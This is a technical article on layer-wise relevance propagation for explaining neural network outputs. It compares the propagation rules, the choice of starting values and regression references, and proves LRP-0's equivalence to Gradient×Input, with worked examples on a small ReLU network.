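# Layer-wise relevance propagation: its formulations, its start and end conditions, and when its rules agree

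## How relevance propagation works

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single output of a neural network, such as an image classifier's score for the class "rooster" on one photograph. It passes the value of that output backward through the network, layer by layer, until every input feature (here, every pixel) has a share of it, called the feature's relevance and written R. Features with positive relevance supported the output, and those with negative relevance counted against it. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method. Later variants differ mainly in the formula that splits the relevance, but also in the value that starts the backward pass and in how they treat the inputs and constants where relevance stops.

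### Attributions

An attribution assigns each input feature a number measuring how much the feature contributed to a chosen output. For image classifiers, Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021), in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe the task as giving every pixel a relevance score for its contribution to the score of one class, which may be the correct class or a different one. The choice of class matters because the same pixel can support one class and count against another.

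For a linear function such as f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂, the terms can serve as the relevances. At the input x = (2, 1), the terms are 4 and −1, which add up to the function's value of 3. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) call an attribution that sums to the function's value a decomposition. They contrast it with sensitivity analysis, which scores a feature by how strongly the output reacts to a small change in it. For this function, one common version of sensitivity analysis returns the squared weights, 4 and 1, at every input, even when x₁ is zero and contributes nothing.

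Each neuron in a deep network is nearly linear, because it adds up weighted inputs and then applies a simple function to the sum. The network as a whole is not a sum with one term per feature, so each feature's contribution can't be read off directly. LRP instead works through the network one neuron at a time, using the terms in each neuron's sum as the contributions of its inputs.

### The forward pass and the backward pass

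A neuron j computes one number, its activation x_j, from the activations x_i of the neurons in the layer below. Each connection has a weight w_ij, which training has set, and the product z_ij = x_i w_ij is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j. Neuron j adds up its contributions and a constant of its own, the bias b_j, which gives

z_j = Σ_i z_ij + b_j,

and then applies an activation function to z_j. The usual one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, z_j): it leaves positive sums alone and replaces negative ones by zero. The last layer of a classifier has one neuron per class and normally no ReLU. The value of such a neuron is the logit of its class, and a further function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities.

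LRP begins with a forward pass that stores all the activations. It then assigns a starting value to the output neuron of interest and zero to the other outputs. In the 2015 algorithm, the starting value is the output f(x). For handwritten digits, Bach and colleagues took this value from the last linear layer, before the softmax. Samek, Arras and colleagues also start from the logit of the class they explain in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*. Other starting values are possible.

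In the backward pass, each neuron j splits its relevance R_j into messages, one to each neuron i that feeds it. Bach and colleagues impose two conditions on the messages. The relevance of a neuron is the sum of the messages it receives from the layer above, and the messages it sends to the layer below add up to its own relevance. The rules that satisfy (or nearly satisfy) these conditions all compute a message as a share K_ij of R_j, where K_ij comes from the forward pass. Adding up the messages that arrive at neuron i gives the recursion

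R_i = Σ_j K_ij R_j.

The matrix of shares is called the kernel of the rule. The term comes from *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026). *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (Binder, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) uses v_ij for the same quantity. K_ij can be negative or greater than 1, so it is not always a share in the ordinary sense.

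*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) identifies this recursion as the general form of LRP in layered networks. The recursion has the same structure as the standard algorithm for computing probabilities in a Markov chain, with K_ij in place of a conditional probability, except that relevance can be negative. The relevance of a path from the output to an input is the starting value times the product of the shares along the path, and the input's relevance is the sum of these values over all such paths.

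Since the kernel depends only on the forward pass, doubling the value at the output doubles every relevance below it. The activation function does not appear in the recursion, and Bach and colleagues point out that, for a given R_j, it does not affect the split among the inputs of neuron j. LRP therefore needs no derivatives, and the same formulas apply even to discontinuous activation functions.

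### Conservation

If the shares K_ij for a fixed neuron j add up to 1, the neuron passes on exactly the relevance it holds. This local property implies a global one. Summing the recursion over a whole layer and swapping the order of the sums gives

Σ_i R_i = Σ_i Σ_j K_ij R_j = Σ_j (Σ_i K_ij) R_j = Σ_j R_j,

so the lower layer holds the same total as the upper one. Repeating the step down to the inputs shows that the input relevances add up to the value at the output. That is conservation, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, derives from it the property known as completeness. Gibaru and Nyiri prove the same result for networks in which connections may skip layers. They compare the condition at each neuron to Kirchhoff's current law for electrical circuits, under which as much current leaves a junction as enters it.

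The sum z_j includes the bias b_j, so a rule that divides by z_j passes only the fraction 1 − b_j/z_j of R_j to the neurons below and assigns the remaining b_j/z_j to the bias. A bias has no neurons beneath it, so its share is not propagated further. Conservation is exact when the total for a layer includes the relevance already assigned to biases on the way down, and only approximate otherwise. Treating the bias as an extra neuron, number 0, with activation 1 and weight w_0j = b_j, extends the local condition to cover it.

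Conservation alone does not determine a rule. Bach and colleagues give a counterexample that splits the output in proportion to the absolute values of the contributions. For the linear function above, with contributions 4 and −1, this gives 3 × 4/5 = 2.4 and 3 × 1/5 = 0.6. These add up to 3, so relevance is conserved, but the second feature receives positive relevance even though it lowered the output. Bach and colleagues therefore define LRP as a set of constraints that different algorithms may satisfy.

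### The propagation rules

The table lists the share K_ij under the five rules that matter most below. The sums run over all neurons k that feed neuron j, with the bias as neuron 0. The notation (a)⁺ means max(a, 0), and (a)⁻ means min(a, 0). Any ratio 0/0 counts as 0.

| Rule | Share K_ij of R_j that goes to neuron i | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | z_ij / Σ_k z_kj | none |
| LRP-ε | z_ij / (Σ_k z_kj + ε · sign(Σ_k z_kj)) | ε > 0 |
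| z+ | (z_ij)⁺ / Σ_k (z_kj)⁺ | none |
| αβ | α · (z_ij)⁺ / Σ_k (z_kj)⁺ − β · (z_ij)⁻ / Σ_k (z_kj)⁻ | α − β = 1, β ≥ 0 |
| γ | x_i (w_ij + γ(w_ij)⁺) / Σ_k x_k (w_kj + γ(w_kj)⁺) | γ ≥ 0 |

LRP-0, LRP-ε and the αβ rule come from the 2015 paper, and the γ rule dates from 2019. Under LRP-0, z+ and γ, the shares of a neuron's relevance passed to its inputs add up to 1 wherever the denominator is not zero. Under LRP-ε they add up to |z_j| / (|z_j| + ε), which is below 1, and ε absorbs the rest. Under the αβ rule they add up to α − β = 1 if the neuron receives contributions of both signs, but not if β is above zero and all contributions have the same sign.

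Names and conventions vary between authors. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls LRP-0 the "z-rule", which is easy to confuse with z+. Some authors leave the bias out of the denominators, as Samek and colleagues did in 2016 for both the z+ and αβ rules. This changes the relevance values whenever a bias would have entered the sum.

The sign of β in the αβ rule depends on the author. Bach and colleagues put a plus sign between the two terms and require α + β = 1, so β must be negative for negative contributions to carry relevance of the opposite sign. Their heatmaps for ImageNet photographs use α = 2 and β = −1. Gibaru and Nyiri keep this form. Samek and colleagues put a minus sign between the terms and require α − β = 1, so the same setting becomes α = 2 and β = 1. Binder and colleagues use a single parameter, with 1 + β in place of α, and write the setting as β = 1. These are all the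 same rule with identical numbers. But using α = 2 and β = −1 in the formula with the minus sign gives shares that add up to 3, so the total relevance can triple at every layer.

From here on, we require α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0. This excludes a few settings that the form with the plus sign, α + β = 1, allows. For example, Bach and colleagues use α = β = 1/2, which gives negative contributions a positive share.

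### An example network

A network with two inputs, two ReLU units and two outputs is large enough to show how the rules behave. It has no biases. Its input is x = (2, 1), and the forward pass gives

- h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) = ReLU(4 − 1) = 3
- h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 3x₂) = ReLU(−2 + 3) = 1
- y₁ = 2h₁ − h₂ = 6 − 1 = 5
- y₂ = h₁ + h₂ = 3 + 1 = 4

To explain y₁, LRP-0 starts with a relevance of 5 on y₁ and 0 on y₂, so y₂ has no relevance to pass on. The contributions to y₁ are 6 from h₁ and −1 from h₂, which add up to 5. Their shares are therefore 6/5 and −1/5, which give h₁ a relevance of 6 and h₂ a relevance of −1.

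Next, h₁ splits its relevance of 6. Its contributions are 4 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, which sum to 3, so the messages are 6 × 4/3 = 8 to x₁ and 6 × (−1/3) = −2 to x₂. The unit h₂ splits its relevance of −1 in the same way. Its contributions are −2 from x₁ and 3 from x₂, which sum to 1, so the messages are −1 × (−2) = 2 to x₁ and −1 × 3 = −3 to x₂.

| Connection | Contribution | Share | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
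| h₁ to y₁ | 6 | 6/5 | 6 |
| h₂ to y₁ | −1 | −1/5 | −1 |
| x₁ to h₁ | 4 | 4/3 | 8 |
| x₂ to h₁ | −1 | −1/3 | −2 |
| x₁ to h₂ | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| x₂ to h₂ | 3 | 3 | −3 |

Adding up the messages at each input gives R₁ = 8 + 2 = 10 and R₂ = −2 − 3 = −5. These sum to 5, which equals both the starting value and the hidden layer's total, 6 − 1 = 5.

The message to x₁ through h₂ is positive because x₁ contributes negatively to h₂, which in turn contributes negatively to y₁. The input x₂ lowers y₁ along both of its paths, by reducing h₁, which contributes positively to y₁, and by increasing h₂. The relevance of x₁ is twice the output, and the negative relevance of x₂ offsets the excess. Gradient×Input, which multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to that input, also gives 10 and −5. There is a systematic reason for this match on ReLU networks.

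### When two rules agree

Claims that two rules, or LRP and another attribution method, are "equivalent" can mean different things. It helps to separate three strengths of agreement, because the known theorems do not all prove the same one.

Two rules have the *same messages* when they send equal relevance along every connection, which also makes the relevances of all hidden neurons equal. Rules with the same kernel and starting value always have the same messages. Rules with different formulas can have the same kernel because, as Gibaru and Nyiri note, multiplying all the quantities that a rule divides up at one neuron by the same nonzero constant leaves the shares unchanged. Samek and colleagues (2016) give an example: the z+ rule has the same messages as Excitation Backprop, which other researchers proposed separately, provided that all activations are non-negative. Excitation Backprop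 uses x_i(w_ij)⁺ where the z+ rule uses (x_i w_ij)⁺, and these can differ when x_i is negative.

Two rules have the *same input relevances* when they assign equal numbers to the inputs, regardless of how the relevance reaches them. In the example network, a rule could keep the hidden relevances 6 and −1 but send 7 and −1 from h₁ to the two inputs, and 3 and −4 from h₂. Every neuron would still pass on exactly the relevance it holds, and the inputs would still receive 10 and −5, although all four messages differ from those of LRP-0. This agreement is enough for someone who looks only at the inputs, but not for someone who wants to know which hidden neurons carried the evidence. A method that has no messages, such as Gradient×Input computed from the derivative, can be compared with LRP only by its relevances.

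Two rules have the *same ranking* when their input relevances are equal up to one positive factor. Starting LRP-0 at 1 instead of 5 in the example gives 2 and −1, which is the earlier result divided by 5. Xiong and colleagues argue that this change of scale is not essential in typical uses, where people draw a heatmap or rank features. Drawing a heatmap often removes the factor. For one family of classifiers, Bach and colleagues divide all pixel scores by the largest absolute score before assigning colours.

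"Same ranking" in this sense requires the input relevances to keep their proportions as well as their order. If LRP-ε with ε = 1 is used at the output of the example network and LRP-0 below it, all hidden and input relevances are multiplied by 5/6, so the ranking is the same as under LRP-0 alone. If LRP-0 is used at the output and LRP-ε with ε = 1 at the hidden units, the messages from h₁ are multiplied by 3/4 and those from h₂ by 1/2, because the two units have different sums. Then x₁ receives 6 + 1 = 7 and x₂ receives −1.5 − 1.5 = −3. The input x₁ still comes first, but these values are not proportional to the 10 and −5 under LRP-0 alone, and a heatmap would show x₂ as weaker relative to x₁ than before.

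## What is placed at the output to start

The backward pass starts from a vector s with one entry per output neuron, and the choice of s determines what the resulting map, the full list of input relevances, explains. *AudioMNIST* (2018), a study of audio classifiers, leaves this choice to the user. Usually, s contains the target's logit and zeros elsewhere. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines LRP with this choice, and *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* removes any final softmax layer first. However, a medical review, *Recent Advances in Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, describes LRP as starting from a classification score between 0 and 1.

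### One output or several

Let m_c be the map that results from placing 1 on output c and 0 on all the others. The recursion only multiplies relevances by fixed shares and adds them up, so the map for any start vector is

R = Σ_c s_c m_c.

The map is linear in the start vector, so the maps for all the common starts follow from m₁ and m₂. In the example network, LRP-0 gives m₁ = (2, −1) and m₂ = (0.5, 0.5), while z+ gives m₁ = (1, 0) and m₂ = (0.75, 0.25). The softmax probabilities are p₁ = 0.73 and p₂ = 0.27, and the log-odds of class 1, log(p₁/p₂), equal y₁ − y₂ = 1.

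| What is placed at the output | Start vector | Map under LRP-0 | Map under z+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of class 1 | (5, 0) | (10, −5) | (5, 0) |
| The value 1 | (1, 0) | (2, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Probability of class 1 | (0.73, 0) | (1.46, −0.73) | (0.73, 0) |
| Log-odds of class 1 | (1, 0) | (2, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Whole output vector | (5, 4) | (12, −3) | (8, 1) |
| Difference of the logits | (5, −4) | (8, −7) | (2, −1) |

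The first four starts put a number on one neuron, so their maps are multiples of m₁ and have the same ranking. Placing a probability on the target neuron gives a map that adds up to 0.73 but still has the logit's proportions, so it doesn't explain the probability. The last two starts mix m₁ and m₂ and produce different proportions. Starting from the whole output vector explains the sum of the logits, which is rarely of interest for a classifier.

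Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch models, effectively starts from the target output. Its code computes normalised relevances in a backward pass, then multiplies them by the target's output score. According to the documentation, however, the attributions sum to 1 and users should multiply them by the output score themselves. This second multiplication preserves the ranking if the score is positive but reverses every sign if it is negative.

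Captum has no default rule for softmax, so it raises an error if the model contains a softmax module and the user has not supplied a rule for it. It also accepts only one target per example. Because propagation is linear in the start vector, a user can still obtain the map for any start vector by computing one map per class, dividing each by its (nonzero) logit to get m_c, and combining the results.

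### Negative target outputs

The table's "same ranking" holds only if the logit is positive. Under LRP-0 with the logit as the start, neuron i receives (z_ic / y_c) · y_c = z_ic, whatever the sign of y_c, so contributions that raise the output get positive relevance even when the output is negative. If the start is 1 or a probability, a negative y_c stays in the denominator and flips every sign in the map.

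By contrast, the z+ rule's shares are never negative, so every nonzero input relevance has the same sign as the starting value. Consider the output e = y₂ − y₁ = −h₁ + 2h₂, which equals −1 in the example. As long as both ReLUs stay active, e = −4x₁ + 7x₂. LRP-0 started at −1 gives (−8, 7), which matches these two terms, and started at 1 it gives (8, −7). Under z+, only h₂ contributes positively to e, and only x₂ contributes positively to h₂. Starting at −1 therefore gives (0, −1), which marks x₂ as evidence against e although x₂ raises e. Starting at 1 gives (0, 1).

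When the output is negative, LRP-0 should start from the output's own value, while z+ should start from a positive value if positive relevance is to mean support. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, avoid negative scores in one experiment by choosing classes from the network's top 100. Negative outputs are harder to avoid in regression, because a network trained on a standardised target gives a negative output whenever its prediction is below the mean.

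### A difference of two logits

The softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a feature that raises all logits equally has no effect on the classification. It still receives relevance when propagation starts from a single logit. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida, 2019) illustrates this with a toy network in which one hidden neuron contributes strongly to two classes. LRP ranks that neuron first for either class, although another neuron determines which of the two is predicted.

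To find out why the network scores class 1 higher than class 2, one can explain the difference y₁ − y₂ in two natural ways.

The first approach leaves the network unchanged and starts from (5, −4). Under LRP-0, the result is the map of y₁ minus the map of y₂, or (10, −5) − (2, 2) = (8, −7). Under z+, the same subtraction gives (5, 0) − (3, 1) = (2, −1).

The second adds a neuron d = y₁ − y₂ = h₁ − 2h₂, connected directly to the hidden units, and starts from its value, 3 − 2 = 1. Under LRP-0, h₁ receives 3 and h₂ receives −2. Then x₁ receives 4 + 4 = 8 and x₂ receives −1 − 6 = −7, the same as before. Under z+, h₁ is the only positive contributor to d and x₁ is the only positive contributor to h₁, so the map is (1, 0).

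All four maps sum to 1, the difference being explained, but only LRP-0 gives the same map both ways. The reason is a cancellation. With the start (y₁, −y₂), hidden neuron i receives

(h_i w_i1 / y₁) · y₁ − (h_i w_i2 / y₂) · y₂ = h_i (w_i1 − w_i2).

With the added neuron, hidden neuron i receives (h_i (w_i1 − w_i2) / d) · d, which is the same quantity. The hidden layer therefore has the same relevances in both constructions, so all messages below it agree too. The argument holds for any weighted sum of outputs, provided that none of the denominators is zero. An exact tie between the classes makes d = 0, which breaks the second construction, but the first still works.

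Under z+, two steps of this argument fail. The denominator for y₁ is the sum of the positive contributions, 6, so it doesn't cancel the starting value of 5. Taking positive parts before subtracting also gives a different result from taking them afterwards. For example, the unit h₂ contributes −1 to y₁ and 1 to y₂. With the start (5, −4), it receives nothing from y₁ and −1 from y₂, which shows that it favours class 2. In the added neuron, its contribution is −2, which z+ discards. The αβ and γ rules also treat positive and negative parts differently, so the two starts generally disagree under them for the same reasons.

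The disagreement is smaller under LRP-ε and arises because ε absorbs a larger fraction of the relevance when the sum is small. With ε = 1 at the output layer, it absorbs a sixth of the relevance on y₁, a fifth of that on y₂, and half of that on d.

### Explaining the softmax probability itself

Gradient×Input can be applied to the probability directly, which is different from placing the probability on a logit neuron. With two classes, p₁ = 1/(1 + exp(−(y₁ − y₂))), and its derivative with respect to y₁ − y₂ is p₁(1 − p₁) = p₁p₂. By the chain rule,

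x_i · ∂p₁/∂x_i = p₁p₂ · x_i · ∂(y₁ − y₂)/∂x_i.

The map of the probability is therefore p₁p₂ times the map of the logit difference. In the example it is 0.197 × (8, −7) = (1.57, −1.38), which ranks the inputs in the same order as the map of the difference, not the map of the target logit. Its entries sum to 0.197, so it does not decompose the probability, which is 0.73.

With more classes, the derivative of the target's probability p_t compares the target with each rival k in turn:

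∂p_t/∂x_i = p_t Σ_{k≠t} p_k · (∂y_t/∂x_i − ∂y_k/∂x_i).

A backward pass that starts at the softmax neuron contrasts the target class with the other classes, weighted by their probabilities. The *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025), which re-examines a contrastive explanation method, identifies this weighted contrast as the difference from a pass that starts at the logit. Starting from the target's log-odds, log(p_t/(1 − p_t)), gives the same ranking as starting from its probability p_t for any number of classes, because p_t is a function of the log-odds alone, with derivative p_t(1 − p_t).

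LRP-0 can also reproduce the log-odds map, since it matches Gradient×Input on ReLU networks. To do so, it must start with y_t on the target and −y_k · p_k/(1 − p_t) on each rival. With two classes, this is again (y₁, −y₂), and starting with only the 1 from the table does not reproduce the map.

### Contrastive starts

Contrastive LRP, which Gu and colleagues proposed, subtracts a map for an opposing concept, such as "non-zebra", from the map for "zebra". They were responding to z+ maps that looked nearly the same whichever class they explained. Their first version spreads the target's score evenly over the other classes. Iwana and colleagues write it as a start vector for a network with N classes:

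s_t = y_t, and s_k = −y_t/(N − 1) for every other class k.

In the example, the starting relevance is (5, −5), which gives (7.5, −7.5) under LRP-0 and (1.25, −1.25) under z+. The start sums to zero, so a conservative rule produces a map that also sums to zero. Gu and colleagues then set the negative entries to zero, which leaves only the features that favour the target and breaks conservation. Unlike the logit difference, this start does not depend on the other classes' logits.

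Gu and colleagues' second version can't be written as a start vector because it changes the rule in the last layer. It negates the last-layer weights that lead to the target neuron, propagates the same score through them, and subtracts the result from the original map. Under LRP-0 the difference would be zero everywhere, because reversing the sign of every contribution leaves the shares unchanged. Under z+, which they use in these layers, the second pass distributes the score over the contributions that were originally negative. In the example, h₁ receives 5 and h₂ receives −5, so the map before rectification is (5, −5). This is equivalent to using the αβ formula in the last layer with α = β = 1, which violates the constraint α − β = 1.

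The even penalty can do harm. In another toy network from Iwana and colleagues, penalties from two rival classes cancel the relevance of the very neuron that supports the target. Their softmax-gradient LRP uses the derivatives of the target's probability as the start instead:

s_t = p_t(1 − p_t), and s_k = −p_t p_k for every other class k.

This start also sums to zero, but it gives larger negative values to the more probable non-target classes. If three classes have probabilities 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01, the start for the first is (0.24, −0.234, −0.006), while contrastive LRP would give the other two equal negative values. With only two classes and a positive target logit, the two starts are proportional, so their maps rank the inputs in the same order under every rule.

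Softmax-gradient LRP doesn't agree with Gradient×Input on the probability, even under LRP-0, because it places the derivatives on the output neurons without multiplying them by the logits. In the example, it starts from (0.197, −0.197) and gives (0.29, −0.29), whereas Gradient×Input gives (1.57, −1.38). The starting values also shrink as p_t approaches 1, and at p_t = 0.999 the target neuron receives about 0.001. Iwana and colleagues divide each map by its largest absolute value for display, which removes this effect.

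In early tests, contrastive starts did better than the plain logit, by varying margins. Gu and colleagues covered a 9 × 9 patch around the most relevant pixel of ImageNet images and measured how far the target neuron's activation fell. On AlexNet, the average drop was 0.162 for LRP and 0.209 for the first contrastive version. On the deeper VGG16, the drops were 0.371 and 0.384, while Guided Backpropagation, a gradient-based method, reached 0.448. Iwana and colleagues reported that softmax-gradient LRP did better than both earlier forms of LRP on VGG16, but did poorly when the target object filled the image or was a minor part of it.

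Such comparisons also depend on how the maps are scored. According to the reproducibility review, a map propagated from the softmax neuron will almost inevitably score better than one propagated from the logit when success is measured by class probability. That result is weak evidence of which start is better for other purposes.

### Reference values in regression

Zero marks the decision boundary for many classifiers, but it has no such meaning for a predicted price or age. In *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) therefore explain f(x) − ỹ, where ỹ is a reference value the user supplies. For example, one could explain why an item is valued at 1200 dollars rather than its usual 1000.

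Placing f(x) − ỹ on the output neuron only rescales the map. Subtracting ỹ from the output bias doesn't help either. Suppose y₁ in the example network is a regression output and the reference ỹ is 4. The shifted output is 6 − 1 − 4 = 1. LRP-0 starts from 1 and assigns 6 to h₁, −1 to h₂ and −4 to the bias, so the inputs still receive 10 and −5. Letzgus and colleagues note that, in general, the explanation stays essentially the same apart from an unexplained term for the bias.

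Their remedy is to change the network in one of two ways. The first is to retrain a copy of it to predict f(x) − ỹ over a chosen range, with the top biases frozen so that training can't just shift them. The second, restructuring, rewrites the last layers without changing the function. It replaces ỹ with reference activations ã_j for the last hidden layer, chosen so that Σ_j ã_j w_j = ỹ, and explains only the excess a_j − ã_j. To find the reference activations, the method subtracts a common amount t from all activations, sets any negative results to zero, and adjusts t until the weighted sum equals ỹ. Large activations, which tend to carry coarse effects, lose most of their influence on the explanation.

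Letzgus and colleagues use an auction as their example. Two bidders offer 1100 and 900, and the price is the higher bid, which a small ReLU network can compute as

½(x₁ + x₂)⁺ + ½(x₁ − x₂)⁺ + ½(x₂ − x₁)⁺.

The three activations are 2000, 200 and 0. Under z+ with no reference value, the bidders receive 650 and 450. If the seller's base price is 1000, only the first bidder accounts for the extra 100, but rescaling the map to total 100 gives the bidders 59 and 41. Restructuring gives t = 100 and reference activations of 1900, 100 and 0, which leaves an excess of 100 in each of the first two units. The bidders then receive 77.5 and 22.5 under z+, which is closer to the correct split of 100 and 0. Restructuring would not improve the result under LRP-0, which gives the bidders 1100 and 0 both before and after, with −1000 on the biases afterwards.

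Letzgus and colleagues tested both remedies on five small datasets, with γ = 2.5 in the first layer and LRP-0 in the second. They compared the maps with Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all subsets of the other features. Compared with rescaling the original map, restructuring lowered the mean squared error by more than 22% and retraining lowered it by 17%. The reduction from restructuring ranged from about 15% to 34% across datasets. To compute the Shapley values, they clipped f(x) − ỹ at zero and kept only cases where ỹ lay between 0 and f(x), so the benchmark doesn't cover predictions below the reference.

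They also restructured a network that predicts age from photographs. For a 96-year-old, a reference of 10 years made all the facial features relevant, while a reference of 80 singled out the area around the eyes.

Other researchers derive the reference from an input. DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP, starts from the output minus the output at a baseline input, and it also subtracts the baseline's contributions when it computes the shares. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (Cui and Fan, 2026) argues for setting the baseline this way in object detectors, which output box coordinates as well as class scores. A detector still outputs boxes and scores for a black image, and the paper uses those values as the reference. It also argues that finding an input that produces a chosen output is almost impossible. This is a problem for methods that need a baseline input, but LRP doesn't need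 one, so its users can still choose a reference value directly.

According to Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, LRP has an implicit reference even when none is specified. For a ReLU network trained to forecast the three variables of the Lorenz-63 system, a standard model of chaos, they treat the all-zero input as this reference. With standardised inputs, zero is the mean state. In the original coordinates, it is a state off the system's attractor, so the explanation would describe departures from conditions the system never visits.

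Higgs and colleagues explain one forecast variable at a time and then add up the absolute relevances. Many geoscience studies combine the outputs first, for example into a regional mean, which needs only one backward pass. Because LRP-0 is linear in the start vector, starting from several outputs at once adds their signed maps, so relevances of opposite sign cancel. In the example network, x₂ has a relevance of −5 for y₁ and 2 for y₂. The combined start gives it −3, while adding the absolute values gives 7. No choice of signs for the two logits in the start vector would give both x₂ its absolute total of 7 and x₁ its absolute total of 12.

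## The basic rule and Gradient×Input

On networks of linear units, ReLUs and max-pooling units, LRP-0 gives every input the same relevance as Gradient×Input does, although LRP-0 computes no derivatives. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues proved this in *Not Just A Black Box* (2016), which presents an early version of DeepLIFT. Ancona and colleagues also credit Kindermans and colleagues with a proof from the same year.

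### The proof

Let f be the activation function, so that x_j = f(z_j), and let g_j be the derivative of the explained output y_c with respect to the activation x_j. The claim is that R_j = x_j g_j for every neuron j. At the inputs, x_j g_j is Gradient×Input.

The proof is by induction, from the output layer down. LRP-0 starts with relevance y_c at the explained output and 0 at the other outputs. The claim holds in this layer because the derivative of y_c is 1 with respect to itself and 0 with respect to the other outputs.

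Now suppose it holds in one layer. LRP-0 gives a neuron i in the layer below the relevance

R_i = Σ_j (x_i w_ij / z_j) · x_j g_j = x_i Σ_j w_ij · (x_j / z_j) · g_j,

and the chain rule gives the derivative for the same neuron as

g_i = Σ_j w_ij · f′(z_j) · g_j.

R_i = x_i g_i if x_j / z_j = f′(z_j) for every neuron j that i feeds. For a linear unit, x_j = z_j, so x_j / z_j and f′(z_j) both equal 1. For a ReLU, both equal 1 when z_j is positive and 0 when it is negative.

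A max-pooling unit outputs the largest of its inputs, and LRP passes all of the unit's relevance to that input. This input has the same activation as the unit, and the derivative of the maximum with respect to it is 1, so LRP-0 and Gradient×Input again assign it the same amount. Both methods assign zero to the other inputs, which completes the induction.

A convolution is a weighted sum, so the theorem also covers convolutional networks. Gibaru and Nyiri prove the theorem for networks in which connections may skip layers.

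Shrikumar and colleagues follow the relevance through two consecutive layers, which shows why the divisions leave no trace. The activation of a hidden unit appears in the numerator of the share above it and in the denominator of the share below it, so it cancels. The last denominator, y_c, cancels against the starting value. What remains for each path is the input times the weights along the path. The four paths in the example network confirm this:

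| Path | Product of shares × starting value | Input × weights |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ to h₁ to y₁ | 4/3 × 6/5 × 5 = 8 | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 |
| x₁ to h₂ to y₁ | −2 × (−1/5) × 5 = 2 | 2 × (−1) × (−1) = 2 |
| x₂ to h₁ to y₁ | −1/3 × 6/5 × 5 = −2 | 1 × (−1) × 2 = −2 |
| x₂ to h₂ to y₁ | 3 × (−1/5) × 5 = −3 | 1 × 3 × (−1) = −3 |

Near the input (2, 1), both ReLUs are active and the output is y₁ = 5x₁ − 5x₂. Gradient×Input therefore gives 2 × 5 = 10 for x₁ and 1 × (−5) = −5 for x₂, which match the sums of the path values. Multiplying each hidden activation by its gradient also gives the hidden relevances, 3 × 2 = 6 for h₁ and 1 × (−1) = −1 for h₂.

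Running ordinary backpropagation once and multiplying the gradient by the input gives the LRP-0 map of a ReLU network. This involves no division, so it needs no ε to keep a denominator away from zero. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, count this as an advantage over computing the rule explicitly.

### Conditions for the match

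The proof holds only if relevance starts as the output's own value and the denominator equals z_j. The denominator must therefore include the bias and omit ε, and no linear unit's sum can be exactly zero.

**A nonzero ε.** LRP-ε multiplies the relevance that passes through neuron j by |z_j| / (|z_j| + ε). With ε = 1 in both layers of the example network, the factors are 5/6 at y₁, 3/4 at h₁ and 1/2 at h₂. The inputs receive

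- x₁: 5/6 × (3/4 × 8 + 1/2 × 2) = 5.83
- x₂: 5/6 × (3/4 × (−2) + 1/2 × (−3)) = −2.5

which sum to 3.33, so ε has absorbed a third of the output. The proportions have changed too. The ratio of x₁ to x₂ is −2.33 instead of −2, because more of the relevance of x₂ goes through h₂, where the sum is small and ε takes half.

With ε = 0.01, the inputs receive 9.93 and −4.95. As ε tends to 0, every factor tends to 1 and the map tends to Gradient×Input. For a close match, ε must be small compared with the smallest sums in the network. The factors multiply along a path, so a deep network loses more relevance than a shallow one for the same ε. Arras and colleagues describe the value of ε as somewhat arbitrary and warn that it can add noise to the explanation or dampen it. One can also choose a large ε to suppress paths through weakly activated units, but the attribution then differs from Gradient×Input.

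Suppose h₁ has a bias of +1, which LRP-0 includes in the denominator. Then h₁ = 4 and y₁ = 8 − 1 = 7. LRP-0 gives h₁ a relevance of 8 and splits it in proportion to the contributions to h₁, which are 4 from x₁, −1 from x₂ and 1 from the bias. The messages are therefore 8, −2 and 2. Adding the unchanged messages from h₂ gives the inputs relevances of 10 and −5, as before. The derivatives have not changed either, so Gradient×Input still agrees. The relevances of the inputs and the bias add up to 10 − 5 + 2 = 7, which equals y₁.

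Leaving the bias out of the denominator, as some authors do, makes the inputs alone account for the output. The unit h₁ then divides its relevance of 8 by 3 instead of 4, and the inputs receive

- x₁: 8 × 4/3 + 2 = 12.67
- x₂: 8 × (−1/3) − 3 = −5.67

These sum to 7, so the rule conserves relevance, but the map is no longer Gradient×Input. In general, leaving out the bias multiplies the relevance that passes through unit j by z_j / (z_j − b_j). This factor is large when the bias supplies most of the sum, and it can be negative. If the contributions of the inputs add up to −1 and the bias is 2, the unit is active with z_j = 1, but the factor is 1/(−1) = −1, so every input of that unit receives relevance of the wrong sign.

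In their main text, Ancona and colleagues write the LRP-ε formula with the bias inside the sum over inputs, which would count it once per input. Their proof adds the bias only once, as the theorem requires.

Arras and colleagues suggest checking an implementation by setting all biases to zero, since the input relevances must then add up to the logit.

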